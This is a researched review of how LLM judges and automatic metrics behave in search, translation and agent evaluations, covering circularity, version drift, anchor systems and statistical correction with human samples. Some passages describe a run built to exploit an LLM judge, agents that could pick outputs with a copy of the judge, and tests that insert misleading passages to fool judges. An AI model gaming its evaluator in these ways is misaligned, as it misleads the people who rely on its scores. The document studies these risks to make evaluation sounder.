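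Aslam and Savell explained this in 2003. In TREC-8, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document, compared with 3 for each non-relevant one. Randomly labelling a document as relevant raises the score of every system that returned it, so systems scored well if their results resembled everyone else's. The method therefore penalised both bad systems, which return unusual documents by mistake, and excellent ones, which find relevant documents that the others miss.

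An LLM judge reads the documents, so it does far better than chance. But Soboroff argues that it is still a program predicting relevance, as a search engine is. When a program's output becomes the answer key, the scores measure how closely each system resembles that program.

### The case for LLM judges

The best-known LLM judge for search is UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of one developed for Microsoft's Bing. It gives a language model a query and a passage and asks for a relevance grade from 0 to 3. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77 runs from 19 teams in TREC's 2024 Retrieval Augmented Generation track. NIST's assessors also judged the results for 27 topics without help from a model.

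Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.890, using nDCG over the first 20 results. In studies by Voorhees and by Parry and colleagues, swapping one human assessor for another gave average taus between 0.88 and 0.94. The UMBRELA study had no second group of assessors, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed on these runs. Still, 0.890 is within the range we would expect from changing assessors.

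On single topics, tau averaged only 0.553, so the two rankings ordered about 22 per cent of the pairs of runs differently. People were also stricter than UMBRELA. Most of these differences cancelled out over the 27 topics, much as differences between human assessors do.

Upadhyay and colleagues also tried having UMBRELA filter the passages before assessors judged them, and having assessors revise UMBRELA's labels. Neither method brought the ranking closer to the fully manual one, and they concluded that involving people had no obvious benefit to justify its cost. But people may have added little because they tend to accept a model's label once they see it. Translators who revised error marks often left deliberately false ones in place, and Soboroff warns that people trust computers more than they should.

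Later studies also found poor agreement on documents but good agreement on rankings. In *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025), one model wrote a rubric from labelled examples and a model from another company applied it. Cohen's kappa with human assessors was between 0.20 and 0.46, depending on the collection and on how the researchers grouped the grades. With the larger of two judging models, tau between the system rankings from model and human labels was still 0.85 to 0.92 for nDCG over the first ten results.

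This agreement can be much weaker under a different measure. On TREC data from 2023, the same rubric's ranking had a Spearman's correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking for nDCG, but only 0.34 for reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. Reciprocal rank depends on very few labels per topic, so errors have little chance to cancel out. Simpler prompts reached about 0.9 on the same data, so a detailed rubric does not necessarily improve agreement.

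### Does a human answer key not set a ceiling too?

Soboroff's main objection to LLM judges is that no system can score higher than the answer key. Suppose documents 1, 2 and 4 are relevant to a topic, but the judge accepts 1, 2 and 3. A system that returns 1, 2 and 4 gets a precision of 0.67, and a system that copies the judge's choices gets 1. Soboroff infers that an LLM judge can't measure a system that is better than the judge, so next year's improved model would look worse than this year's.

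Soboroff accepts that the same reasoning applies to a human answer key. If organisers scored a second assessor's choices as a run, that run would get less than full marks. Soboroff even regards reports of superhuman scores on such tests as measurement error. But he still sees human judgment, rather than a model's, as the right ideal because search engines exist to extend what people can do.

That is a reason to prefer human judgments in principle, but the ceiling matters less than the argument suggests, because a limit on scores need not put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong on 20 per cent of documents, while two systems are right about 95 and 90 per cent of them. If their errors are independent of the judge's, the first system will agree with the judge on 77 per cent of documents (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) and the second on 74 per cent. Both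 systems are more accurate than the judge, and the judge still ranks them correctly, although the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.

Shared errors are much more harmful. Suppose a third system is right about only 85 per cent of documents, but the judge also makes four fifths of its errors. The system and the judge are then both right on 77 per cent of documents and both wrong on 12 per cent. They therefore agree on 89 per cent, which puts the worst of the three systems first by 12 points.

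Human assessors also share errors with systems, particularly when researchers have tuned those systems to old judgments. But anyone can run the judge's model, or a closely related one, inside their own system and call it thousands of times a second, which isn't possible with a human assessor.

### When systems contain the judge

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, describe a run that Clarke's team at Waterloo designed to exploit an LLM judge and entered in the 2024 track. The team pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under NIST's assessors. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so keeping the official prompt secret would probably not have stopped them.

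An LLM judge can also be a useful part of a search system. When the same team used one to reorder the organisers' baseline run, the run rose from ninth place to fourth according to the human assessors. Developers therefore have good reason to use LLM judges even if they don't want to manipulate the results.

Clarke and Dietz simulated a future in which everyone does so by reordering every run using UMBRELA's labels. They then scored the new runs with those labels and with the human ones. The table shows tau between the two resulting system rankings. The human scores determine which systems count as the top 60, 20 or 15.

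| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs reordered with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The reordered runs were better by human standards, but UMBRELA greatly overrated them. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

The fall in tau is harder to interpret. The systems became more alike because they all used the same labels to order their results. The human scores of those 12 systems span only 0.04, so a second assessor might have reordered them too. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 also existed before the simulation. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that with 27 topics some of the differences may be noise. The inflated scores and the deliberately designed run support their argument more strongly than the low tau among the top systems does.

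They also cite experiments by Balog and colleagues, in which LLM judges clearly favoured search systems that rank with language models. But the same researchers found no general bias towards text written by a language model, even when the same model family wrote and judged the text.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) tested one model, Jev, both as a judge and as part of a search system. Jev returns a choice or a score instead of text, which makes it cheap to run. As a judge, it gave exactly the same grade as the reference labels for 53 to 65 per cent of documents, but its ranking of search systems was close to the ranking produced with the experts' labels (tau between 0.90 and 0.93). As part of a search system, it raised nDCG by 90 per cent on a collection of web passages labelled by language models and by 13 per cent on a collection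 of legal documents labelled by legal experts. Circularity may explain some of the difference, but the legal documents were also much longer, and Jev had fewer of them per query to choose from.

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that an LLM judge becomes less reliable once developers adopt it. Researchers validate a judge on systems that don't contain one. Developers then add the judge to their systems because it improves them, so the validation no longer applies to the systems people want to compare. This happened with translation metrics at WMT25, where Tencent had trained its system on metrics closely related to those that ranked it first.

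Dietz points out that the obvious defences are weak. Organisers can average several judges, vary the prompts or hide the labels, but developers can average judges and vary prompts too. A better defence is to give the judge information that a model can't work out from the request, such as a list of facts that a person has chosen. Dietz admits that such lists are getting harder to write, because models can guess more and more of what is on them.

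### Inflated grades and wrong reasons

Rankings can hide many errors in individual verdicts. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models grade passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. Choosing only between relevant and non-relevant, the models were too generous on 19 to 45 per cent of passages and too strict on 2 to 11 per cent. With four grades to choose from, they were too generous on 45 to 67 per cent.

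These percentages understate the effect on the answer key, because most passages are not relevant. In the 2019 data, the assessors accepted 27 per cent of passages. Qwen-3-8B, the model that agreed with them most, wrongly accepted 20.6 per cent of all passages and wrongly rejected 6.1 per cent. It therefore accepted about 41.5 per cent in total, and the assessors had judged only about half of those relevant.

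The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave its chosen grade an average probability of 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. Organisers who send only low-confidence cases to people would miss most of these errors.

Comparing two passages worked better. Yu and colleagues showed models each pair in both orders, and the models changed their choice on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85 to 93 per cent of the time. A changed choice is therefore a much better warning of error than low confidence, and checking for one takes only a second call to the model.

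When Carterette and Soboroff simulated bad assessors, generous errors were the type that disrupted rankings. Several of the studies above still found good rankings with generous judges, probably because all the systems benefited about equally. But Yu and colleagues found that shortening a passage consistently lowered its grade, even when the meaning stayed the same, so a search engine that prefers short passages would be at a disadvantage.

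*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) checked whether models judge documents relevant for the right reasons. It used a collection of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text. In relevant articles, the assessors had also highlighted 51 to 62 per cent of the text that GPT-4.1-mini highlighted, depending on the examples in the prompt and the year of the topics. The model did worse when the relevant text was scattered. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was less precise when only a small part of a long article was relevant, and it often highlighted more than half of the article.

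Saha and colleagues don't report how well two people's highlighting would match, so some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement about where a relevant passage begins and ends. Their results also show that changing the judge's model can reverse the direction of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B accepted at least 90 per cent of the relevant articles but correctly rejected only about 30 per cent of the highly ranked non-relevant ones. GPT-4.1-mini rejected nearly 80 per cent of those, but it missed 39 per cent of the relevant articles in one year's topics and 28 per cent in the other's.

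Both studies used small models. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes, but size alone may not solve the problem. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompted models and found that neither the larger models nor those that reason before answering agreed better with assessors. The paper suggests that judging relevance depends less on reasoning than on knowing what a particular assessor counts as relevant.

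### Teaching a small model one assessor's standard

Soboroff makes an exception for judges that have information the systems lack, such as a model trained on human judgments for the test topics. Gienapp and colleagues built such judges from monoT5, a small passage-ranking model. For each topic, they trained a separate add-on using 64 to 256 documents that the topic's assessor had judged, then used it to judge the rest of the pool.

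They measured agreement with the assessors using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The small classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.88 and the prompted models 0.32 to 0.58. The next table gives the average Spearman's correlation between each method's ranking of systems on a single topic and the ranking from the full human judgments.

| How the unjudged documents were labelled | First 10 results | First 50 results |
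|---|---|---|
| All non-relevant | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Prompted models | 0.64–0.85 | 0.79–0.87 |
| Small classifiers | 0.84–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 |

The classifiers' advantage over the best prompted models was clear for the first 50 results, but not always statistically significant for the first ten. The comparison is uneven because the prompted models saw at most eight of the assessor's verdicts, but the classifier method needs only an ordinary graphics card.

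A classifier trained on one topic is also less useful for cheating, because it can't judge other topics. Gienapp and colleagues warn that a developer who builds one into a search system is training on the test. Organisers have to rescore every system with the extended answer key before comparing old and new results.

This is a promising answer to pooling bias, because assessors could judge part of a pool and a classifier could extend their judgments to documents that later systems find. It would be harder to use for agents. If the recommendation for search carries over, a benchmark would need about 100 to 200 judged attempts at each task. BASALT collected well over that, with about 760 comparisons per task, but GDPval, with three outputs per model, would reach it only after testing dozens of models. A small classifier also may not learn to judge a spreadsheet or a video as easily as a passage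 of text.

### TREC starts to test the judges

*TREC Auto Judge*, an outline of the Auto-Judge track, reports that organisers have been choosing an LLM judge for each track as they saw fit. Auto-Judge participants all receive the same anonymised runs from other TREC tracks and must predict a score for every system. The human judgments come later, so model developers cannot have trained on them.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports first results from a pilot with runs from three 2025 tracks: Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG), RAGTIME and DRAGUN. DRAGUN systems write reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article. The pilot tested simple judges based on two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and a baseline that used no language model and scored answers on length and matching words. The figures are Kendall's tau correlations with the official leaderboards.

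| Track and official score | Baseline | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN, support for the reader | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| RAG, coverage of vital facts | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| RAGTIME, coverage of facts | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

These values are much lower than UMBRELA's 0.89 on search results. At a tau of 0.5, a quarter of the pairs of systems are in the wrong order. Counting words beat both language models on DRAGUN. The highest values, those on RAGTIME, are the least informative because a program based on Llama 3.3 produced the official scores. These values therefore measure how well one language model agrees with another, and the Llama judge may have had an advantage.

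The two models date from 2024 and the prompts were basic, so these results are a starting point for the track and only weak evidence about the best judges available now. They do suggest that success at grading single passages doesn't carry over to grading whole reports, which are closer to what agents produce.

The 2026 test should provide better evidence. TREC Auto-Judge released its runs on 26 August, extended the deadline to 14 October and will compare the entries with human assessments after November's TREC conference. Participants can submit their judge as a program, so the organisers can run it on later years' systems. The organisers can also test whether misleading passages inserted into the documents cause it to make errors.

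### Judging what agents did

A judge of agents often has to read a long record of clicks, screenshots and messages instead of a short passage. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested 12 LLM judges on 1,302 records of web agents attempting tasks from five benchmarks. Experts had reviewed every attempt for success, side effects and needless repetition.

No judge was best on all five benchmarks. The most precise one missed about 17 per cent of the successful attempts, and about 30 per cent of the attempts it passed were failures. For the benchmarks' own rule-based checks, those figures were 44 per cent and about 16 per cent.

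These judges are more than a year old. Judges may also do better if they don't have to read the whole record at once. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge called WebJudge that lists the task's requirements, picks out the important screenshots and then gives a verdict. It agreed with people about 85 per cent of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without the agents' success rate, which affects how much agreement to expect by chance.

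Both projects concern web tasks where success is fairly clear once someone has studied the record. GDPval's tasks are harder to specify. Experts agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, and GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts by about three quarters of that margin above chance.

Research proposals are even harder for a language model to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal from each of 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

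With 92 pairs the standard error is about 5 points, so a true score of 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from guessing. Picking the best of several models adds luck. If five models had all guessed, the highest score would have averaged 56 per cent. The results therefore show that rapid progress on other tasks has not brought an obvious improvement on this one, but not that the newer models are worse judges than the older one. The same models can prove difficult theorems, but a program can check a proof, and nobody has an equivalent check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

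Circularity may be a bigger problem for agents than for search engines. An agent can produce ten drafts, use a copy of the judge's model to grade them and submit the highest-scoring one, even if its developers didn't intend to cheat. The judge may also be less capable than the agent, in which case it needs information the agent didn't have, such as the correct total for a set of accounts or a note from the task's author on what most people get wrong.

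### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence supports using LLM judges during development, where developers compare many versions of a system and an occasional wrong choice does little harm. It also supports using them to separate good systems from clearly worse ones, if people have recently checked the judges on similar systems and tasks. Testing a judge on passages of text is not enough to justify using it on reports or agents.

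LLM judges can also reduce how much people have to read. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed, and a judge performs like the most precise one in *AgentRewardBench*. It will pass about 36 attempts, 25 of them correctly. If people review only those 36, they will do about a third of the work and still find 25 of the 30 successes. They should also read a random sample of the rejected attempts, because the judge may miss one agent's successes more often than another's.

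Soboroff also suggests using a model to check the assessors' work for mistakes. This suits long records, where a person can easily miss one bad step. The organisers should send each suspected mistake to a second person without revealing the model's judgement, since asking the first assessor to reconsider would encourage them to defer to the model.

An LLM judge should not decide the order of the leading systems, particularly if their developers could have used a similar model to train them or to select their output. It also should not be the only source for an absolute success rate. In the example above, it would give 36 per cent instead of 30. Organisers who can't afford to have people judge everything can correct the LLM judge's rate by having people judge a random sample of outputs, but the sample has to come from the systems they are judging now.

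## How do measures drift, and how can years be compared?

A score can change from one year to the next even when no system has got better or worse. The scoring program may have changed, new assessors may apply a different standard, or an unchanged metric may handle the new material badly. Scores from different years are therefore weak evidence of progress unless the organisers rejudged some old systems alongside the new ones. People can also correct an automatic score by judging a small sample of a system's output by hand, but this saves less work than one might hope, and every system needs its own sample.

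### One translation, several BLEU scores

BLEU counts matching words, so the score depends on how a program splits text into words. If a program splits "rich-text" into two words, a translation that contains it can earn two matches instead of one. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) measured the effect by scoring the output of one WMT 2017 system with several common ways of preparing the text. On BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, the system's German–English translations scored 31.2 with one method and 33.0 with WMT's own program. Across 12 translation directions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 points, which is larger than the improvements many papers reported.

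Adding a second reference translation made an even bigger difference, raising the system's English–Finnish score from 22.0 to 25.3. A popular English–German test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not say which they had used. Post could not establish whether the scores in "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, were case-sensitive.

Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations and prepares all the text itself, so that researchers can't alter the references by accident. It also prints a short line recording the settings and the program's version, for authors to copy into their papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), the review of 769 papers by Marie and colleagues, found that authors often left this line out. Many also copied BLEU scores from other papers and compared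 them with their own without knowing how the others had prepared the text.

### When a provider updates the judge

An LLM judge can change much more than BLEU can, and its users may be unable to prevent it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the grades that 12 models gave the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows how the average grade changed when a newer model replaced an older one, and how well each model's grades correlated with people's.

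| Change of judge | Change in average grade | Correlation with people, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its grades fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if its students' writing had not changed. Checking the correlation with human grades would not have revealed this, because a correlation stays the same when every grade falls by the same amount.

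A new judge can also change the ranking. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. Changing the version replaced between 37 and 59 per cent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 per cent.

LLM judges also give different verdicts when the same version is rerun, which explains much of this turnover for Qwen but little of it for Gemma. For Qwen, 37 per cent of the top group changed, 12 points more than when the same version was rerun. For Gemma, 39 per cent changed, 35 points more than in a rerun. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran a fixed version of GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdict changed on 21.2 per cent of 500 prompts, while the overall score moved by only about one point. To measure the effect of an update, evaluators therefore also need to run the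 old version twice.

Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, giving 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so someone reading a few reviews could easily have missed the problem. It could, however, tell good work from bad when it reviewed code.

It is hard to predict whether a new version of a judge will be stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but the newer Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor. A newer judge is also not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive versions of the MiniMax model on four sets of human judgments, and no update reliably improved accuracy.

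### New assessors and new scales

Campaigns seldom learn how much a change of assessors matters, because they tend to change other things at the same time. BASALT moved to a new pool of workers in the year its agents improved. WMT has also changed its methods repeatedly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses WMT datasets whose human scores come from marked errors in 2022, direct ratings in 2023 and error span annotation in 2024. Lavie reports that in 2025 the organisers also began choosing source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate. Even the same systems and assessors would therefore probably have produced lower scores that year.

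Changing the wording of a scale can also change what its scores mean. WMT told its 2025 annotators that 66 out of 100 meant "good" and 33 meant "flawed". Under the 2026 instructions, a translation that scores 66 needs light proofreading. Annotators could reasonably give the same translation different scores in the two years.

Even the number of translations on the screen affects scores. In the test of contrastive error span annotation, the same human translations scored nearly six points higher when annotators saw three translations at once instead of one. A campaign that switched from one to three between two years could therefore have reported progress even if the translations had not improved.

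Training can make people much more consistent. Sunkavalli found that, on four sets of English school essays, the average grades of two trained human raters differed by no more than 1 per cent of the scale, whereas the averages of 11 LLM judges were spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it. This is partly because the range among 11 judges is naturally wider than the gap between two, but after adjusting for that, the LLM judges' averages still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. Replacing one trained person with another may therefore shift scores less than replacing one model with another, at least in a task with an established grading guide.

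### An unchanged metric on new material

A metric can also become less accurate because the text it scores has changed. To measure this properly, researchers need to keep everything else the same. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) did so with 18,800 human annotations in three language pairs. It used the same six translation systems throughout, and the same annotators within each language pair, for news and for two technical subjects that the metrics had not been developed on.

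Most of the metrics' apparent robustness to the new subjects disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues accounted for random errors in the human scores. Those errors had limited how closely any metric could agree with the scores. On texts about chemistry, agreement was between 0.78 and 0.83 for the metrics and 0.96 for people.

A metric's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other. Suppose a metric's agreement with people rises from 0.70 on news translations to 0.80 on chemistry translations, while agreement between two people rises from 0.75 to 0.96. The metric has fallen from 0.05 below human agreement to 0.16 below. Its agreement with people rose only because chemistry translations are easier to judge consistently.

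More unusual material can reverse a metric's rankings. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) examined Russian subtitles containing memes, which a good translator often has to replace with something different in English. Three neural metrics that had done very well at WMT had near-zero or negative correlations with the human judgments on average. For the meme passages, they tended to give higher scores to literal translations that the human judge ranked low. The metrics were at a disadvantage because they had no reference translation, but developers often use metrics without one.

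LLM judges have the same weakness. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge loses its agreement with people because users' requests have changed. Organizers of an agent benchmark that adds new kinds of work each year should expect this, even if they never update the judge.

### Re-judging old systems

Organisers can detect most of these changes by keeping some old systems as anchors. It works as follows.

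1. The organisers choose several old systems, from weak to strong, and keep their outputs.
2. They mix these outputs with the new ones, without labels, and have the current judges score everything.
3. They compare each anchor's new score with its old one.
4. If all the anchors have moved by about the same amount, the organisers can convert scores from one year's scale to the other's. If some have risen and others have fallen, they should compare only scores from the same year.

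In this invented example, A, B and C are anchors and D is new.

| System | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| B | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| C | 50 | 43 | −7 |
| D | – | 72 | – |

D is eight points better than A and would probably have scored about 78 last year, but comparing only the published winners' scores would suggest a gain of only two points over A's 70.

Zhang and Yang propose a similar test for a new LLM judge. The test takes about 200 calls on a small set of proposals. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient than the old one, users can adjust its scores. If it ranks the proposals differently, they need to rescore all the old work. If it gives almost everything the same score, they shouldn't use it.

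An average shift can hide a change in order. The newer Gemma was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Adding a constant to its scores would have brought one group closer to the old scale and moved the other further away. Anchors can also misestimate the size of a shift if they differ from the rest of the material. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchor proposals, but 0.73 on the full set.

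The smaller the change organisers want to detect, the more anchor items they need. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays was usually enough to notice four of the five updates, but the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100. The changes in individual essays' grades had a standard deviation of at least 47 points. With 20 essays, the standard error is at least 47/√20, or 10.5 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point change reliably. With 100 essays, it can be as low as 4.7.

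Anchors also corrected the comparison between versions. When Sunkavalli adjusted each Sonnet version using 100 essays with human grades, the false decline of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average. A single adjustment would typically leave an error of about 7 points. The adjustment doesn't make the judge accurate on individual essays, though. With a pass mark of 600 points, the older Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays before adjustment. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10 per cent, but it wrongly passed 16 per cent.

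Ratings based on comparisons need anchors too. If the 2022 BASALT judges had also compared some of the 2021 recordings with the new ones, the organisers could have fitted a single rating model to both years and compared the two winners directly.

Judging old outputs again can reveal a change in the judges, but not whether this year's tasks are harder. To find that out, the organisers have to run the old systems on the new tasks, as Amazon did with its 2017 socialbot. This is difficult with agents that depend on a company's servers. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4, so the model never graded the English essays. At least one of the systems rerun for comparison should therefore be a model whose weights the organisers can download and keep.

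### Fixed versions and yearly tests

Organisers who use an LLM judge can follow sacreBLEU's example and publish the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. They should also publish how their software extracts a score from the judge's answer, because a change in that step can look like a change in quality. Yang and colleagues ran debates between LLM judges using software that counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for option A. They had not recorded how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from the debate.

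When a provider retires the old judge, the simplest solution is to rescore all the saved outputs with the new one. This is cheap with an LLM judge and expensive with human judges. If both judges are available at the same time, the organisers can publish both sets of scores for the same year.

Even a metric with a fixed version can become less reliable on new kinds of text or systems, so WMT tests metrics against new human judgments every year. It runs several old metrics unchanged alongside the new ones. In 2025 the old metrics included COMET-22, with its software version stated, and BLEU, with its settings line from sacreBLEU. Because the old metrics are fixed, a change in their ranking must come from the translations, the human judgments or the competing metrics.

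In the 2025 test, the best metrics for scoring single passages were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, three older methods that compare a translation with a reference. They beat trained metrics that had been stronger in recent years, a result Lavie describes as unexplained. Anyone who chose a metric based on an earlier year's results would not have known that it had lost its lead.

For most language pairs in 2025, WMT also had two people judge each translation in its human evaluation, so it can treat the second person's judgments like the scores of another metric. This gives the human figure that Schmidt and colleagues recommend. An agent benchmark could do the same at little cost by having two people judge a sample of each year's work.

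### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

People can also correct a metric by judging a sample of the tasks. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and averages 0.62 on an automatic metric. People judge a random 100 of the tasks and give an average score of 0.55, while the metric's average for the same 100 is 0.64. The metric is therefore about 0.09 too high, and the corrected score is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53.

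This method is called prediction-powered evaluation. The same calculation can start from the human score:

corrected score = H + λ × (M_all − M_sample).

Here H is the average score people gave, M_all is the metric's average on all the tasks, and M_sample is its average on the tasks that people judged. With λ = 1, the result is 0.55 + (0.62 − 0.64) = 0.53. The metric's scores suggest that the judged tasks were slightly easier than the full set, so the formula lowers the human average by 0.02.

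The number λ controls how much the metric counts. Setting it to zero gives the human average alone. The best value is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from the metric's scores, which organisers can estimate from the sample. With the best λ, the variance of the corrected score is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × (N − n)/N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, n is the number of tasks that people judge, N is the total number of tasks, and ρ is the correlation between human and metric scores. Since σ²/n is the variance with human judgments alone, the second factor shows what the metric contributes. The table assumes n = 100, N = 1,000 and σ = 0.3.

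| Correlation ρ | Standard error | Human judgments needed for the same precision without the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 0.022 | 179 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 369 |

The metric saves little human work unless its scores correlate strongly with human scores. When people judge only a tiny part of a large set, the share of work saved is close to the square of the correlation, ρ², so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter. If human and metric scores have the same spread and the organisers use λ = 1 instead of choosing the best value, the metric makes the estimate less precise whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

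### How much work it saves

Gao and colleagues applied the method to WMT data from 2022 to 2024. They compared two systems at a time, so the relevant correlation is between the systems' difference in human scores and their difference in metric scores on each passage. The table shows the average share of human judgments that the best metric could save on five of their six datasets, with BLEU for comparison.

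| Dataset | Best metric | Saving | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |

These savings are modest even though the metrics rank systems well. A metric can get the average difference between two systems right while making large errors on single passages, and those errors limit the saving. For English–German, an older version of COMET came closest to people's judgements of which systems were better, but it would have saved only 9.1 per cent of the human work.

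Organisers can often save more judging work by having people judge both systems on the same passages. On the three 2022 datasets, using different passages for each system more than doubled the variance of the human comparison, so the same precision would have taken more than twice as much judging. On the 2023 datasets, the variance increased by only 16 to 18 per cent.

Even a small percentage saving can be worthwhile when experts do the judging. GDPval needs roughly 2,000 hours per model, so a 15 per cent saving would be 300 hours. However, the method also needs many extra tasks for the metric to score. These cost almost nothing in translation, but long agent tasks can be expensive to run.

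The stronger argument for the method is that it avoids the metric's bias. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, an LLM judge, without human correction, its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. The intervals were narrow because GEMBA had scored many passages, but many were centred too far from the true difference. With human correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95 per cent of the time and were still narrower than those from the human sample alone.

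Very small samples of human judgments can also make systems look different when they aren't. In simulations with 20 judged items, the usual significance test wrongly found a difference up to 12.3 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. A permutation test stayed close to 5 per cent. It repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random on each item and counts how often this produces a lead at least as large as the observed one.

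### Why the sample must be random and new

The correction is valid only if the judged tasks represent the rest. Suppose the metric scores easy tasks 0.05 too high and hard tasks 0.20 too high, and the benchmark has equal numbers of each. The right correction is −0.125. If people review only the hard tasks, because those seem to need checking most, the organisers will subtract 0.20 and underrate the agent. Organisers may still send hard tasks to people, but they must weight the results to match the whole benchmark or leave them out of the correction.

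Each system also needs its own sample. Suppose the organisers reuse the correction of −0.09 for a new agent that scores 0.70 on the metric, and report 0.61. If its developers trained it against a similar metric, the metric may overrate it by 0.20, in which case people would have scored it 0.50. The organisers can't detect this from the old sample because it contains none of the new agent's work.

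If only the metric changes, as when a provider updates an LLM judge, the organisers can run the new version on the same outputs and use the existing human judgments to calculate a new correction. They can't correct for a change in the assessors this way, because the method treats the human scores as the truth. If next year's assessors are six points stricter, the corrected scores will also fall by about six points, and the organisers can only find out why by having the anchors re-judged.
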